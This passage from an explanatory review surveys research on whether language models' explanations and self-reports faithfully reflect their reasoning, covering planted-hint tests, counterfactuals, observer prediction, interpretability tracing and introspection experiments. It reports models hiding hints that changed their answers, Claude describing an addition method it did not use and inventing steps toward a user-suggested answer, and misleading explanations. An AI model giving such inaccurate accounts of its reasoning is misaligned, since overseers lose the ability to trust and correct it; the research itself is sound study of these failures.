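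*Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (Saxena, Janzen and Maaß, 2026) tested this explanation with short stories about what people know and do. In an invented example of such a story, a man buys a sealed box without knowing that the vase inside is broken. One question asks whether he knows, and another asks whether he will pay or complain. The small model Llama-3.1-8B answered 99.4% of the questions about mental states correctly, but only 28.9% of those about behaviour. Guessing between the two options would have scored 50%, so something was systematically leading the model to the wrong answer, beyond a failure to use what it knew.

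Reminding the model of the person's mental state raised its score on behaviour to 63.2%, closing about half of the gap without changing the model. Adding brief training on a related question and its answer raised the score to 69.7%. These gains suggest that the gap between recognising a fact and using it isn't fixed. But the help didn't always carry over. Showing the model an answered question raised its score on behaviour to 66.0% but lowered its score on judging whether the behaviour was reasonable from 26.2% to 14.0%. Saxena and colleagues also note that improvement after such help doesn't prove that the model already had all the necessary knowledge. They tested only three open models, the largest with 20 billion parameters.

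An evaluator can find out which kind of failure a model has by setting each task twice, once with the correct rule in the prompt and once without it. A model that calls 2100 a leap year only when the rule is missing can follow the rule but doesn't use it unless the prompt states it. If the model makes the same mistake with the rule in the prompt, it can't apply the rule.

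## Testing an explanation against the model's later answers

An evaluator can also ask a model to explain one of its own answers. If asked why 2024 is a leap year, the leap-year model might reply that 2024 is divisible by 4 and isn't a century year. Those are good reasons for a correct answer, but the model never checked for century years. If asked why it called 2100 a leap year, it might reply that 2100 is divisible by 4. This explanation accurately describes what the model did, even though the reason is bad and the answer is wrong.

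An explanation is plausible if it convinces the reader, and faithful if it accurately describes what determined the answer. The explanation for 2024 is plausible but unfaithful, and because the answer is right, a reader would not notice that the model misunderstands the rule. Anyone who knows the rule can see the misunderstanding in the explanation for 2100, which is faithful.

Readers can easily judge whether an explanation is plausible, but faithfulness is harder to judge because, as *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) points out, nobody has a record of a model's true reasons to compare with its explanation. Most tests therefore use the model's behaviour, since an explanation of one answer usually implies something about other answers. If the model took century years into account, it would answer differently for 2100 and 2104. It calls both of them leap years, so its explanation for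 2024 was wrong about at least one of its reasons.

### Planted hints

Researchers can know part of the reason for a model's answer by putting it in the prompt. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) traces this method to a 2023 study by Miles Turpin and colleagues, who added misleading cues to prompts, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert. The cues changed the models' answers, but the models rarely mentioned them in their reasoning. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues tested two reasoning models with six kinds of hint. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time.

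Young repeated the experiment with 12 open models, including DeepSeek-R1, on 498 multiple-choice questions:

1. Ask the question without a hint.
2. Ask it again with a hint that points to a particular wrong answer.
3. Keep the case only if the model switches to that wrong answer.
4. Check whether the model's reasoning acknowledges the hint.

The score is the share of these switches in which the model acknowledged the hint. Five of the hints were written statements that a Stanford professor favoured the answer, that the model itself had chosen it in an earlier conversation, that it appeared in the question's hidden data, that the automatic grader expected it, or that it came from a stolen answer key. Together they produced 10,276 switches.

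DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged the hint in 74.8% of its switches, nearly twice the earlier figure of 39%. Young gives three likely reasons. The new hints were more explicit (they added the professor's credentials, for example), the judge accepted a broader range of acknowledgments, and the company serving the model might have updated it. Because all three may have changed at once, the comparison doesn't show how much each one mattered.

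A companion paper does isolate the effect of the judge. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, applied three judges to the same 10,276 cases:

| Judge | DeepSeek-R1 | All 12 models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Keyword search | 91.6% | 74.4% |
| Keyword search, then a panel of three language models | 94.8% | 82.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74.8% | 69.7% |

The choice of judge alone therefore moved DeepSeek-R1's score by as much as 20 points. It also changed the ranking of the models. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first with 98.9% under the keyword search and panel, but seventh with 68.3% under Claude.

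The judges disagreed most about the professor hint. The keyword search and panel counted 97.3% of those cases as faithful, while Claude counted only 53.9%. Claude was the stricter judge in 883 cases and the more lenient in two. The keyword search looked for any mention of the hint, while Claude had to decide whether the reasoning depended on it. For example, a model might write, "The professor suggests B. Let me check," and then give a bad argument for B. It has mentioned the hint but presented its own argument as the reason. That may be enough for a reader who only needs a warning that a hint was present, but an evaluator who wants to know whether the model can explain how it reached its answer should use the stricter standard.

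The result also depends on which text the judge reads. In a rougher keyword count, Young found acknowledgments in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning but only 28.6% of their final replies. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young suggests that models suppress the acknowledgment. The explanation may be simpler: the prompt told them to select one answer, so a short reply would omit the hint along with most of the reasoning.

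A high score on a hint test is weak evidence of understanding. A model that writes "the answer key says B, so I choose B" explains its choice faithfully but may not understand the question. The test also covers only the planted cause. If a model rarely follows hints, there are few cases to score, however well or badly it explains its ordinary answers.

### Asking the model what would change its answer

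An evaluator can also ask the model what change to the question would have changed its answer. Researchers call the reply a self-generated counterfactual. The reply is a specific prediction, which the evaluator can check by asking the model the changed question in a new conversation.

A counterfactual is valid if it really changes the model's answer, and minimal if no smaller change would do so. Suppose a model rates a patient with a blood pressure of 150 as having a high risk of heart disease, but would answer "low risk" at 130 or below. It is then asked what blood pressure would have changed its answer. A reply of 100 is valid but tells the doctor little about where the answer changes. A reply of 140 describes a smaller change but is invalid, because the model would still answer "high risk". The best reply is 130, which is both valid and minimal.

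Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, tested seven models on three simplified prediction tasks: whether a person earns more than $50,000, whether a house costs more than $1.5 million, and whether a patient has heart disease. Each task had only two to four features and fewer than 2,000 possible inputs. The researchers could therefore collect a model's answer to every input and find the nearest one that changed it. They measured how far a valid counterfactual overshot:

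$$\text{excess distance}=d(x,x')-d(x,x^*)$$

Here $x$ is the original input, $x'$ is the model's counterfactual, and $x^*$ is the nearest input that changes the answer. The distance $d$ runs from 0 to 1, where 1 is the distance between opposite extremes of the data.

When the researchers only asked for a change that would alter the prediction, the models nearly always gave a valid one. The changes from OpenAI's o3 were valid every time on all three tasks, but their average excess distance was 0.16 for income, 0.42 for houses and 0.50 for heart disease. When o3 had to change a house so that its own prediction would rise above $1.5 million, it proposed the largest house in the data (four floors, four bathrooms, five bedrooms and 10,000 square feet) 46% of the time. A model could give this safe answer without being able to predict its own threshold at all.

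When the researchers asked for the smallest change that would work, the models mostly made changes that were too small. On the income task, average validity fell from 97% to 36%. Across all models and tasks, the models found a minimal counterfactual 14.9% of the time, compared with 2.9% when the prompt didn't ask for the smallest change.

Mayne and colleagues tested other possible explanations for the invalid counterfactuals. To check whether the models' thresholds were too unstable to predict, they reworded the prediction question 50 times, and 91.4% of the invalid counterfactuals from Llama 3.3 70B on the income task stayed invalid under every rewording. They also tested separately whether models could compare distances, which o3 did perfectly. In 30 samples of reasoning from one DeepSeek model, the model never tried to predict its own answer and treated the threshold as belonging to some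 other model that it couldn't examine. Giving it a six-step plan for predicting its own behaviour raised validity on the house task only from 21.4% to 23.3%.

These models date from 2025 or earlier, so the percentages may be out of date. The requests for a minimal change give better evidence about self-knowledge, because a model can succeed with an extreme change without having any self-knowledge. But finding an exact threshold is a demanding test. A doctor might explain accurately that high blood pressure was the reason for a diagnosis and still be unable to name the reading at which the diagnosis would have changed.

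### Letting an observer predict the next answer

A more forgiving test is whether an explanation helps someone else predict what the model will do, a property called simulatability. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026), a model answers a question and explains its answer. A second language model, the observer, then predicts how the first model will answer a similar question, once without the explanation and once with it.

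The gain in accuracy shows how much the explanation helped. An observer who is already right 95% of the time has little room to improve, so the researchers divide the gain by the largest possible gain:

$$\text{normalized simulatability gain}=\frac{\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{with}}-\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{without}}}{1-\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{without}}}$$

If accuracy rises from 80% to 86%, the gain is

$$\frac{0.86-0.80}{1-0.80}=0.30$$

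The observer made 20 mistakes in 100 predictions without the explanation and 14 with it, so the explanation removed 30% of the mistakes, a gain of 0.30. This is a net figure, since the explanation might have corrected nine predictions and spoiled three. A gain of 1 means that the observer made no mistakes with the explanation, and a negative gain means that the observer made more mistakes with it than without it. The measure becomes unstable when the observer is already very accurate. An increase in accuracy from 98% to 99% gives a gain of 0.50, although only one more prediction in 100 is right.

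The team tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of questions from seven datasets, covering subjects such as diabetes, employees leaving their jobs, and moral dilemmas about whom a car should hit. The two questions in a pair usually differed in one or two features, such as a patient's age and cholesterol. Both questions came from existing data, which avoids the odd combinations of features that editing a question can produce. Five models, including some of the 18, served as observers.

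Every model's explanations helped on average. Normalized gains ranged from 11% to 37%, and accuracy rose by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. Gains also varied by subject, averaging 42.8% for diabetes and only 6% for the moral dilemmas.

The researchers call an explanation highly misleading if it misled all five observers. Such explanations made up about 15% of those from the smallest Qwen model and 6% to 9% of those from the larger commercial models the researchers list. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between continuing straight, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It continued straight and explained that, with equal numbers on both sides, it would avoid taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it swerved and killed the men. An observer who believed the explanation would have predicted that it would continue straight again.

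When the models predicted income, changing a person's education or occupation made a misleading explanation more likely, while changing their sex, race or age made almost no difference. The models seem to have had trouble describing how they used the most relevant facts, rather than mostly hiding social bias.

Random variation in the models' answers also limits the gain. Even an observer who always predicted a model's most likely answer would sometimes be wrong. For Qwen3-32B, the researchers estimated that such an observer would achieve a gain of 77.8%, compared with the 35.6% that the model's explanations produced. Randomness therefore accounts for less than half of the shortfall from 100%.

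### Whether another model's explanation works as well

An explanation might help an observer just by mentioning things that matter to any model. To check this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a different family's model that had given the same answer. They used the three best models from each family.

| Family of the model being predicted | Gain from its own explanation | Gain from another model's explanation | Difference, percentage points |
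| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |

A model's own explanations were consistently better than other models' explanations, and the researchers take this as evidence of privileged access. But the other models' explanations provided 88% to 95% of the same gain, so most of the benefit came from reasons that another model would also have given. Similarly, outsiders in Nisbett and Wilson's studies could guess the reasons people gave for their own behaviour.

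The small remaining advantage could have causes other than privileged access. The substitute explanation came from a model that gave the same answer to one question but might have answered related questions differently. A fairer test would give another model many of the first model's answers to study before asking it to explain the first model's behaviour. If those explanations were still worse than the first model's own at predicting its later answers, the case for privileged access would be stronger.

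Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, also found that much of the benefit of seeing a model's reasoning wasn't specific to the model that wrote it. They gave three small models questions about Wikipedia passages and had GPT-5 mini predict their answers to other questions about the same passages. Seeing the reasoning that a model wrote before answering raised the share of exactly right predictions by 18 to 24 percentage points, while explanations written after the answer raised it by only 3 to 4 points. Llama's reasoning raised it by 24.0 points when GPT-5 mini was predicting Llama, and still by 18.2 points when it was predicting the other two models.

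In one case, the observer read in a model's reasoning that the passage mentioned an Office of Western Medicine but no Office of Eastern Medicine. The observer then correctly predicted that the model would decline to say when the Eastern office was founded. This information is about the passage and would help predict any careful reader's answer. Explanations can therefore pass a prediction test partly by helping the observer with the task.

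Hong and Roth also tested how much an explanation's wording mattered. They used software to find the sentence in the passage that most influenced a model's answer. Quoting that sentence in a fixed template improved predictions by 10 to 17 points. Having a language model turn the software's findings into a more fluent explanation improved them by only about 2 points, so an explanation that reads better may be no more useful for predicting the model.

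### Whether the cited reasons carry the answer

Some explanations name the factors behind an answer. A factor is necessary if changing it would change the answer, and sufficient if keeping it while removing the others would preserve the answer. Suppose a model rejects a loan application because of a low income and a past default, either of which would be enough. An explanation that cites the low income passes a test of sufficiency but fails a test of necessity, because the model would still reject the application for the default if the income were higher.

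Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026), in *Necessary or Sufficient?*, measured both. If $M(x)$ is the model's answer to input $x$, the two scores for a factor $f$ estimate

$$\mathrm{PN}(f)=\Pr\left(M(x_{-f})\neq M(x)\right),\qquad \mathrm{PS}(f)=\Pr\left(M(x_{+f})=M(x)\right)$$

where $x_{-f}$ is the input with only $f$ changed, and $x_{+f}$ is the input with $f$ kept and the other changeable factors removed. In one task, models matched clients described by 18 facts to one of 13 financial advisors. In the other, they rated how risky a prompt was. Each time, the model named the three factors that had influenced it most, in order. The researchers tested Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and four reasoning settings of GPT-5.4.

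| | Matching advisors | Rating risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correlation of the stated order with necessity | 0.35 | 0.43 |
| Correlation of the stated order with sufficiency | 0.35 | 0.58 |
| An uncited factor was more necessary than a cited one | 57.6% | 25.8% |
| An uncited factor was more sufficient than a cited one | 58.1% | 8.9% |

The stated order was informative but unreliable. The omission rates for the two tasks aren't directly comparable, because each client had 15 uncited facts while a risky prompt had at most one or two uncited risks. The test compared the strongest uncited factor with the weakest cited one. With that many uncited facts and only three trials of each change, one uncited fact could easily appear stronger than the weakest cited one by chance.

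The risk task also shows how plausibility can influence an explanation. The models cited attempted jailbreaks (tricks for getting around a model's safety rules) more often than any other risk, but harmful requests had more effect on their ratings. An attempted jailbreak may sound like a more serious reason. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) looks for the same kind of mismatch by comparing the concepts that most affect a model's answers with those its explanations mention.

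More reasoning helped GPT-5.4 choose factors but didn't consistently help it rank them. With reasoning off, it left out a more sufficient factor for 76% of clients, compared with 40% at the highest setting. The correlation between its stated order and necessity rose as reasoning increased, then fell at the highest setting.

Many explanations are free text and don't name factors from a fixed list. *What LLMs explain is not what they believe* (Nguyen, Ravfogel and Ranganath, 2026) extends the sufficiency test to such explanations. The model answers a question and explains its answer. It then uses the explanation to generate other inputs that the explanation could fit, and answers those too. If the explanation is sufficient, the new answers should match the original.

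The result can depend on which inputs the test includes. Suppose a model uses the full leap-year rule but explains its answer for 2024 only by saying that 2024 is divisible by 4. This explanation is sufficient for the years from 1901 to 2099, since the model answers yes for every year in that range that is divisible by 4. It is insufficient if the test also includes 1900 and 2100, which are divisible by 4 but aren't leap years. Nguyen and colleagues prove that the choice of inputs can change the result in this way whenever an explanation doesn't fully determine the model's answer.

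Nguyen and colleagues let the model choose the inputs because its choices reflect which cases it treats the explanation as covering. This should make the test easier to pass, but they still found the explanations generally insufficient. Larger or more accurate models did little better.

Another approach is feature attribution, which estimates how much each word of a question contributed to a piece of the model's output. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (Admoni, Amir and colleagues, 2025) calculated these estimates once for a model's answer and once for its explanation, then compared the two rankings of words. If "sails" and "windy" led the model to its answer, they should also have strongly influenced the explanation. The study covered more than 85,000 answers and 428,000 explanations from two small Llama models.

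The average rank correlation was 0.11 to 0.22 with an attribution method that removes words and measures the effect, and 0.39 to 0.46 with one that traces influence through the network's calculations. Models trained to improve their scores also improved on new subjects, but improvement on one attribution method didn't carry over to the other. The two methods evidently measure different things, so neither score is a general measure of faithfulness. The scores were also nearly the same for right and wrong answers, so they didn't indicate whether the model understood the question.

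As Nguyen and colleagues point out, attribution tests don't check the content of an explanation. The leap-year model's answer and its explanation for 2024 would both depend heavily on the number 2024, so the test could find them closely aligned even though the explanation describes a check the model never made.

### Reasoning text compared with stated confidence

*Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) compared explanation and confidence directly. The study gave eight models and model settings a document that contradicted a fact, such as one naming the wrong director of a film. Each model had to follow either the document or its own knowledge, and it wrote out its reasoning, a confidence rating from 1 to 5 and an answer.

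For obscure facts, each model saw the same false claim in two situations. In one, the document arrived after the model had already given an answer. In the other, the prompt told the model to rely on its own knowledge because the document might contain errors. In 71 cases, a model followed the document in one situation and rejected it in the other. Jeripity Venkata removed phrases such as "the document says" and "based on my knowledge", then used software to score how similar the two pieces of reasoning were:

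| Pieces of reasoning compared | Average similarity |
| --- | --- |
| Same question, opposite answers | 0.784 |
| Same question, same answer | 0.817 |
| Different questions | 0.140 |

Reasoning that led to opposite answers was 96% as similar as reasoning that led to the same answer. When a document called the Japanese astronomer Tsutomu Seki a politician, Claude Sonnet 4.6 partly accepted the claim once and rejected it once. Both times it wrote that he was an amateur astronomer who discovered a comet in 1965 and taught guitar.

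For obscure facts, a model's confidence correlated weakly (0.134) with whether it had known the answer before seeing the document, accounting for about 2% of the variation. Models with lower confidence were also more likely to follow the document. Jeripity Venkata concludes that people monitoring a model should look at its confidence rather than its arguments.

The evidence for that advice is weak. The software will rate two texts about the same astronomer as similar even if he is a politician in one and not in the other. The models were choosing between two sources, so a faithful account of the choice would include which source they trusted and why. Jeripity Venkata removed the phrases where some of that account would appear. The high similarity shows that models give much the same facts whichever way they decide, but it doesn't show that their stated reasons were false.

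Confidence was not reliable for every model either. Claude's ratings had almost no overall correlation with its decisions, because it often followed the document with high confidence when told to rely on its own knowledge. GPT-4o was the only model whose reasoning clearly changed with its answer, though it had just 12 such pairs. In some initial experiments, however, Mayne and Kang's team found that explanations helped observers more when the model had stated higher confidence.

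### Why the tests disagree

The tests give different verdicts partly because each one checks a different implication of an explanation. The leap-year model's explanation for 2024, that the year is divisible by 4 and isn't a century year, would pass some of them and fail others:

| Test | What the evaluator does | Likely result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attribution | Compares the words behind the answer with the words behind the explanation | Passes, since both depend on "2024" |
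| Sufficiency | Tries other years that fit the explanation, such as 1996 and 2028 | Passes, since the model says yes to all of them |
| Necessity | Changes one stated reason at a time | Passes for divisibility, since 2023 gets a no; fails for century years, since 2100 gets a yes |
| Self-generated counterfactual | Asks for a year that would get a no | Passes if the model offers 2025, fails if it offers 2100 |
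| Prediction by an observer | Has someone predict the model's other answers | Helps with ordinary years, misleads on 2100 |
| Planted hint | Adds a misleading suggestion | Doesn't test these reasons |

The published results conflict less than their titles suggest. An explanation that removes a third of an observer's mistakes will pass a test of whether it helps but fail a test of whether it fully accounts for the model's answers.

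As with tests of confidence, the later questions should include some on which the rule and a likely shortcut give different answers. Even then, the observer has to work out what a prose explanation predicts, whereas a program like those in PotARCin makes exact predictions.

Chance affects the results too. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) notes that the same model can give different answers to the same prompt, and that removing a comma can change its answer. A model that switches answers after a hint may therefore have switched for another reason, and a test would then wrongly count its explanation as unfaithful for not mentioning the hint. *ICE* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) objects that existing tests often lack a chance baseline, and compares each explanation with random ones.

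Repeating every question helps separate real effects from noise. Anthropic does this in CHIVE, a system that looks for the causes of unexpected behaviour. It collects 30 responses to each prompt, then runs 5 to 15 experiments in which it edits the prompt and measures how often the behaviour still occurs. Models trained on the results became much better at predicting whether an edit would change their own behaviour, even in settings left out of the training. They may have learned what tends to change language models' behaviour in general, so the improvement doesn't by itself show that they have access to their own reasons.

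## Testing self-reports against internal activity

Behavioural tests compare a model's explanation with its other answers. They can't expose a false explanation if the method it describes would give the same answers as the method the model uses. Researchers have to examine the model's internal computation to detect this.

### How a model adds 36 and 59

In Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to add 36 and 59 and told it to answer in one word, so it couldn't write out any working. They then traced which features contributed to the answer. A feature is a pattern of internal activity that researchers can link to something recognisable, such as a number ending in 9.

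Two paths worked in parallel:

- A rough path combined "something near 36" with "something near 60" and put the sum near 92.
- An exact path dealt only with last digits. It worked like a memorised table, in which a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5.

The two paths together produced 95, the closest number to 92 that ends in 5. A rough estimate can be off by as much as 4 and still lead to the right answer.

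When the researchers asked Claude how it had got 95, it described the schoolbook method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens. They traced the answer again in this longer conversation and found the same two paths.

This false explanation would do well in a behavioural test, because both methods give 95. Even some mistakes would look the same, since forgetting the carry gives 85 and an estimate that was too low could too. An observer who believed the explanation would predict most of the model's answers correctly.

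Anthropic suggests that Claude learns to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations that people have written, but has to develop its own methods of calculating without writing anything down. Zhang gave a similar explanation for why models failed, whereas Claude added correctly.

### Poor understanding or poor self-knowledge

Under the functional definition, understanding addition means being able to add in different settings, so the mismatch doesn't count against Claude's understanding. The tracing produced some evidence that Claude has this ability.

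The feature for adding a 6 and a 9 was also active in texts that never mention addition. In a table of astronomical measurements where earlier observations had lasted 38 or 39 minutes, it was active where the model predicted that an observation starting at minute 6 would end at minute 45. In a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, it helped the model calculate the year, 1995, from the volume number and the journal's founding date. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for adding two numbers that end in 9, the predicted year changed to 1998.

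Using the same component in such different settings is close to what the functional definition requires, but it doesn't show how far the ability extends. An estimate good enough for two-digit sums may be too rough for ten-digit ones, so longer sums would need to be tested. Claude clearly did not know how it had reached its answer.

In other cases, the same model's explanation matched its internal activity. Researchers described a pregnant woman with high blood pressure and abdominal pain, and asked which other symptom a doctor should check for. Claude suggested visual disturbances and gave pre-eclampsia as the reason, although the prompt hadn't mentioned it. Features for pre-eclampsia were active before Claude answered. When researchers suppressed them, Claude instead suggested decreased appetite, which fits a different diagnosis.

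When asked for the cosine of a large number, Claude did lack the ability it claimed. It said it had done a calculation, but the researchers found no trace of one. If the user suggested an answer, Claude sometimes worked backwards to find steps that would lead there.

Even for short prompts, the tracing method captures only a fraction of the computation, and some of what it finds may be an artefact of the tools. Researchers needed a few hours to understand the results for each prompt. If changing a feature changes the answer, that is good evidence that the model used the feature, but failing to find a feature is much weaker evidence that the model didn't use it.

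### Checking the concepts an explanation names

Bhan, Vittaut and colleagues (2026), in *NeuroFaith*, automate part of this comparison. Their method has three steps:

1. A second language model lists the concepts that the explanation gives as reasons for the answer.
2. An interpretability tool checks each concept against the hidden states in the part of the network that matters most for the answer.
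3. The faithfulness score is the share of concepts that pass.

If the explanation names $p$ concepts and the tool gives concept $c_i$ the score $I(c_i)$, then

$$F=\frac{1}{p}\sum_{i=1}^{p}\mathbf{1}\left[I(c_i)>0\right]$$

where the term in the sum is 1 if the concept's score is positive and 0 otherwise.

The meaning of a pass depends on the tool. One tool checks only whether the hidden states represent a concept, while another estimates whether the concept influences the answer. For example, the leap-year model explains that 2024 is divisible by 4 and isn't a century year. Its hidden states may well represent the second fact even though its answer doesn't depend on it. The explanation would then score 1 on representation but only 0.5 on influence.

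Bhan and colleagues used the representation version for two-step questions, such as naming the home country of the director of the film *Persona*. The model has to identify the director, Ingmar Bergman, and then his home country, Sweden. An explanation passed if the director it named also appeared in the model's hidden states. The researchers checked this with Patchscopes, a tool that has a language model describe a hidden state in words.

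| Model | Questions answered correctly | Explanations that passed, right answers | Explanations that passed, wrong answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 2, 2 billion parameters | 7.1% | 48.4% | 57.6% |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion | 16.6% | 60.8% | 55.0% |
| Gemma 2, 27 billion | 22.3% | 68.8% | 60.2% |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 21.2% | 51.1% | 32.6% |

Many explanations of wrong answers passed the test. A model might identify the director correctly but get the country wrong, or it might use the wrong director and name that same person in its explanation.

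Even when the largest Gemma model answered correctly, 31% of its explanations failed. It may have memorised a direct link between the film and the country, then worked out the director only when it had to explain. Patchscopes may also have missed the director's name.

A pass is limited evidence because the tool has to find the name in only one of several hidden states, and the name's presence there doesn't prove that the answer depended on it. Anthropic tested for this dependence with a similar question, which asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. When the researchers replaced Claude's internal concept of Texas with that of California, its answer changed from Austin to Sacramento.

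Neither version of the score penalises omissions, so an explanation that names a real but minor reason and leaves out the main one can still get full marks.

### What researchers require of introspection

Anthropic and Bhan's team tested whether self-reports were accurate. Other researchers ask whether models can introspect, that is, whether an accurate report comes from the model's own internal states rather than a good guess. They disagree partly because they define introspection differently.

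*Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025) proposes a lightweight definition of introspection, under which a model's report of an internal state must be accurate and partly caused by that state. In one example, a model judged its own temperature, the setting that controls how randomly it picks words, from a sentence it had written.

Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, think a self-report can be accurate and caused by the state it describes without being introspective. They imagine an experimenter who takes a sleeping person's temperature and shows them the thermometer when they wake. The person can correctly report a fever, and the fever caused the report, but this isn't introspection. They say introspection requires a process that is more reliable than any an outsider could use with the same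 amount of computation or less.

They then had four models write factual, neutral or "crazy" sentences at various temperatures. The models nearly always reported a high temperature after a crazy sentence and a low one after a factual sentence, whatever the real setting. Each model judged its own temperature no better than other models judged it, and no better than chance. But temperature is an unusually hard test, because the setting takes effect only after the network has computed its probabilities. The network could detect it only indirectly, for example from having written words to which it had given a low probability.

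In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic sets four conditions for introspective awareness: accuracy, grounding, internality and metacognitive representation. Singh and colleagues require privileged access and second-order computation. The second of these is similar to Lindsey's metacognitive representation.

| Condition | What it requires | A report that fails |
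| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | The report is true | Claude's claim that it carried the 1 |
| Grounding | A different internal state would have led to a different report | A model describes itself as a transformer only because its training taught it to |
| Internality | The state affects the report inside the network, not through text already written | A model notices from its earlier replies that it keeps mentioning bread |
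| Metacognitive representation, or second-order computation | The network represents something about its own state | A model starts a sentence with "I am thinking about" and an artificial push towards the word "love" completes it |
| Privileged access | The report uses information that an outsider with the same input lacks | A model judges its temperature from the style of its sentence |

### The evidence for access

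*Looking Inward*, by Felix Binder and colleagues, tests whether a model can predict its own behaviour better than another model trained on that behaviour can. For example, if a model would complete the phrase "Near the summits of Mount" with "Fuji", it has to predict the second letter of that completion without writing it out. The researchers trained each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, trained another model on the same examples, and tested both on new sets of prompts.

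| Model whose behaviour was predicted | Accuracy predicting itself | Accuracy of the other model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama) |

Each model predicted its own behavior better than the other model did, so a difference in capability alone can't explain the advantage. More training examples didn't close the gap, as GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at about 35%.

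The researchers also changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on 1,000 of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers, without any further practice at self-prediction. On prompts where its behaviour had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time.

Binder and colleagues suggest that the models use self-simulation, which means computing the answer internally and then extracting the requested property from it. This would explain why they couldn't predict properties of long outputs, such as the main character's name in a story they would write. They also had no advantage in predicting whether they would change an answer when the user questioned it. Llama predicted this about itself with 74.5% accuracy, and GPT-4o predicted it about Llama with 76.5%.

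Predicting an answer doesn't require knowing the reasons for it. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, tested knowledge of reasons by giving GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini artificial preferences. They invented 100 characters who each made one kind of choice, such as Macbeth choosing between condos. Each option had five attributes, and the character preferred the option with the higher score:

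$$\text{score}=\sum_{i=1}^{5} w_i\,a_i$$

Here $a_i$ is the value of an attribute, such as ceiling height, and $w_i$ is a random weight between −100 and 100. The researchers trained the models on 50 choices per character but never showed them the weights. They used the models' new choices to estimate which weights the models had learned. In separate conversations, they asked the models how heavily they weighed each attribute. They then trained the models on examples of accurate reports and tested them on other characters.

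| Correlation between reported and actual weights | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Artificial preferences | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Artificial preferences, after training in reporting | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| The model's original preferences | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Original preferences, after training in reporting | 0.71 | 0.70 |

At a correlation of 0.5, the reports account for a quarter of the variation in the weights, and at 0.75 they account for just over half. The highest correlation found in people is about 0.80.

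This design guards against the plausible guessing that Nisbett and Wilson found in people. A model can't use common sense to guess random weights, and the reports of the original, untrained models had almost no correlation with those weights (0.10 and −0.01). But common sense could help a model guess the original preferences, so the design doesn't guard against guessing there.

Learning to make the choices may also have taught the models a description of their preferences. They could then report the weights from memory, without examining how they were making a decision. Plunkett and colleagues say they are agnostic about whether the models introspected.

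Lindsey manipulated Claude's internal states. To represent a word such as "dust", he recorded Claude's activity in response to "Tell me about dust" and subtracted its average activity for other words. He then added this pattern to Claude's hidden states while asking whether it detected an injected thought. A trial succeeded only if Claude reported an injection before mentioning the word and identified the word correctly.

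At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials. It reported no injections in 100 trials without one. Choosing the best settings afterwards can inflate a result, but the lack of false alarms makes guessing an unlikely explanation. The injections didn't make the model say yes more often to unrelated questions, so a general bias towards saying yes doesn't explain the result either.

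Most trials failed, some in strange ways. When Lindsey injected the concept "ocean", the model denied detecting anything and added that the ocean remained calm. When he didn't explain the experiment and asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, just 2 of 50 responses suggested awareness of the injected concept.

Later studies support parts of the result. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) also found that changing a model's hidden states affected its reports when the visible text stayed the same. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues found that an open Qwen model usually denied that a concept had been injected, even though its middle layers contained clear signs of detecting it. When they added a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, detection rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false alarms rose by only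 0.6%. With nine possible concepts, the model's answers carried 1.05 bits of information about which one had been injected, compared with 3.17 bits for perfect identification of nine equally likely concepts.

### The evidence against

Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) object in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* that Binder's study didn't control for similarity between models, since Llama and GPT-4o differ in many ways. Their own study of 21 open models included very similar ones, which were versions of the same model trained from different random starting values.

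They used pairs of sentences such as "The dogs bark" and "The dogs barks" (an invented example). For each pair, they measured a model's direct preference from the probabilities it gave to the sentences:

$$\Delta_{\text{direct}}=\log P(S_1)-\log P(S_2)$$

The researchers also asked the model which sentence was better English. If the model could introspect, its answers should match its own probabilities more closely than they match the probabilities of a nearly identical model.

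Models' stated preferences had a correlation of at most 0.25 with any model's probabilities. After the researchers accounted for similarity between models, a model's stated preferences matched its own probabilities no better than they matched other models'. The same was true when models chose the better of two words to continue a text, even when the text was a random string of words and there was no right answer.

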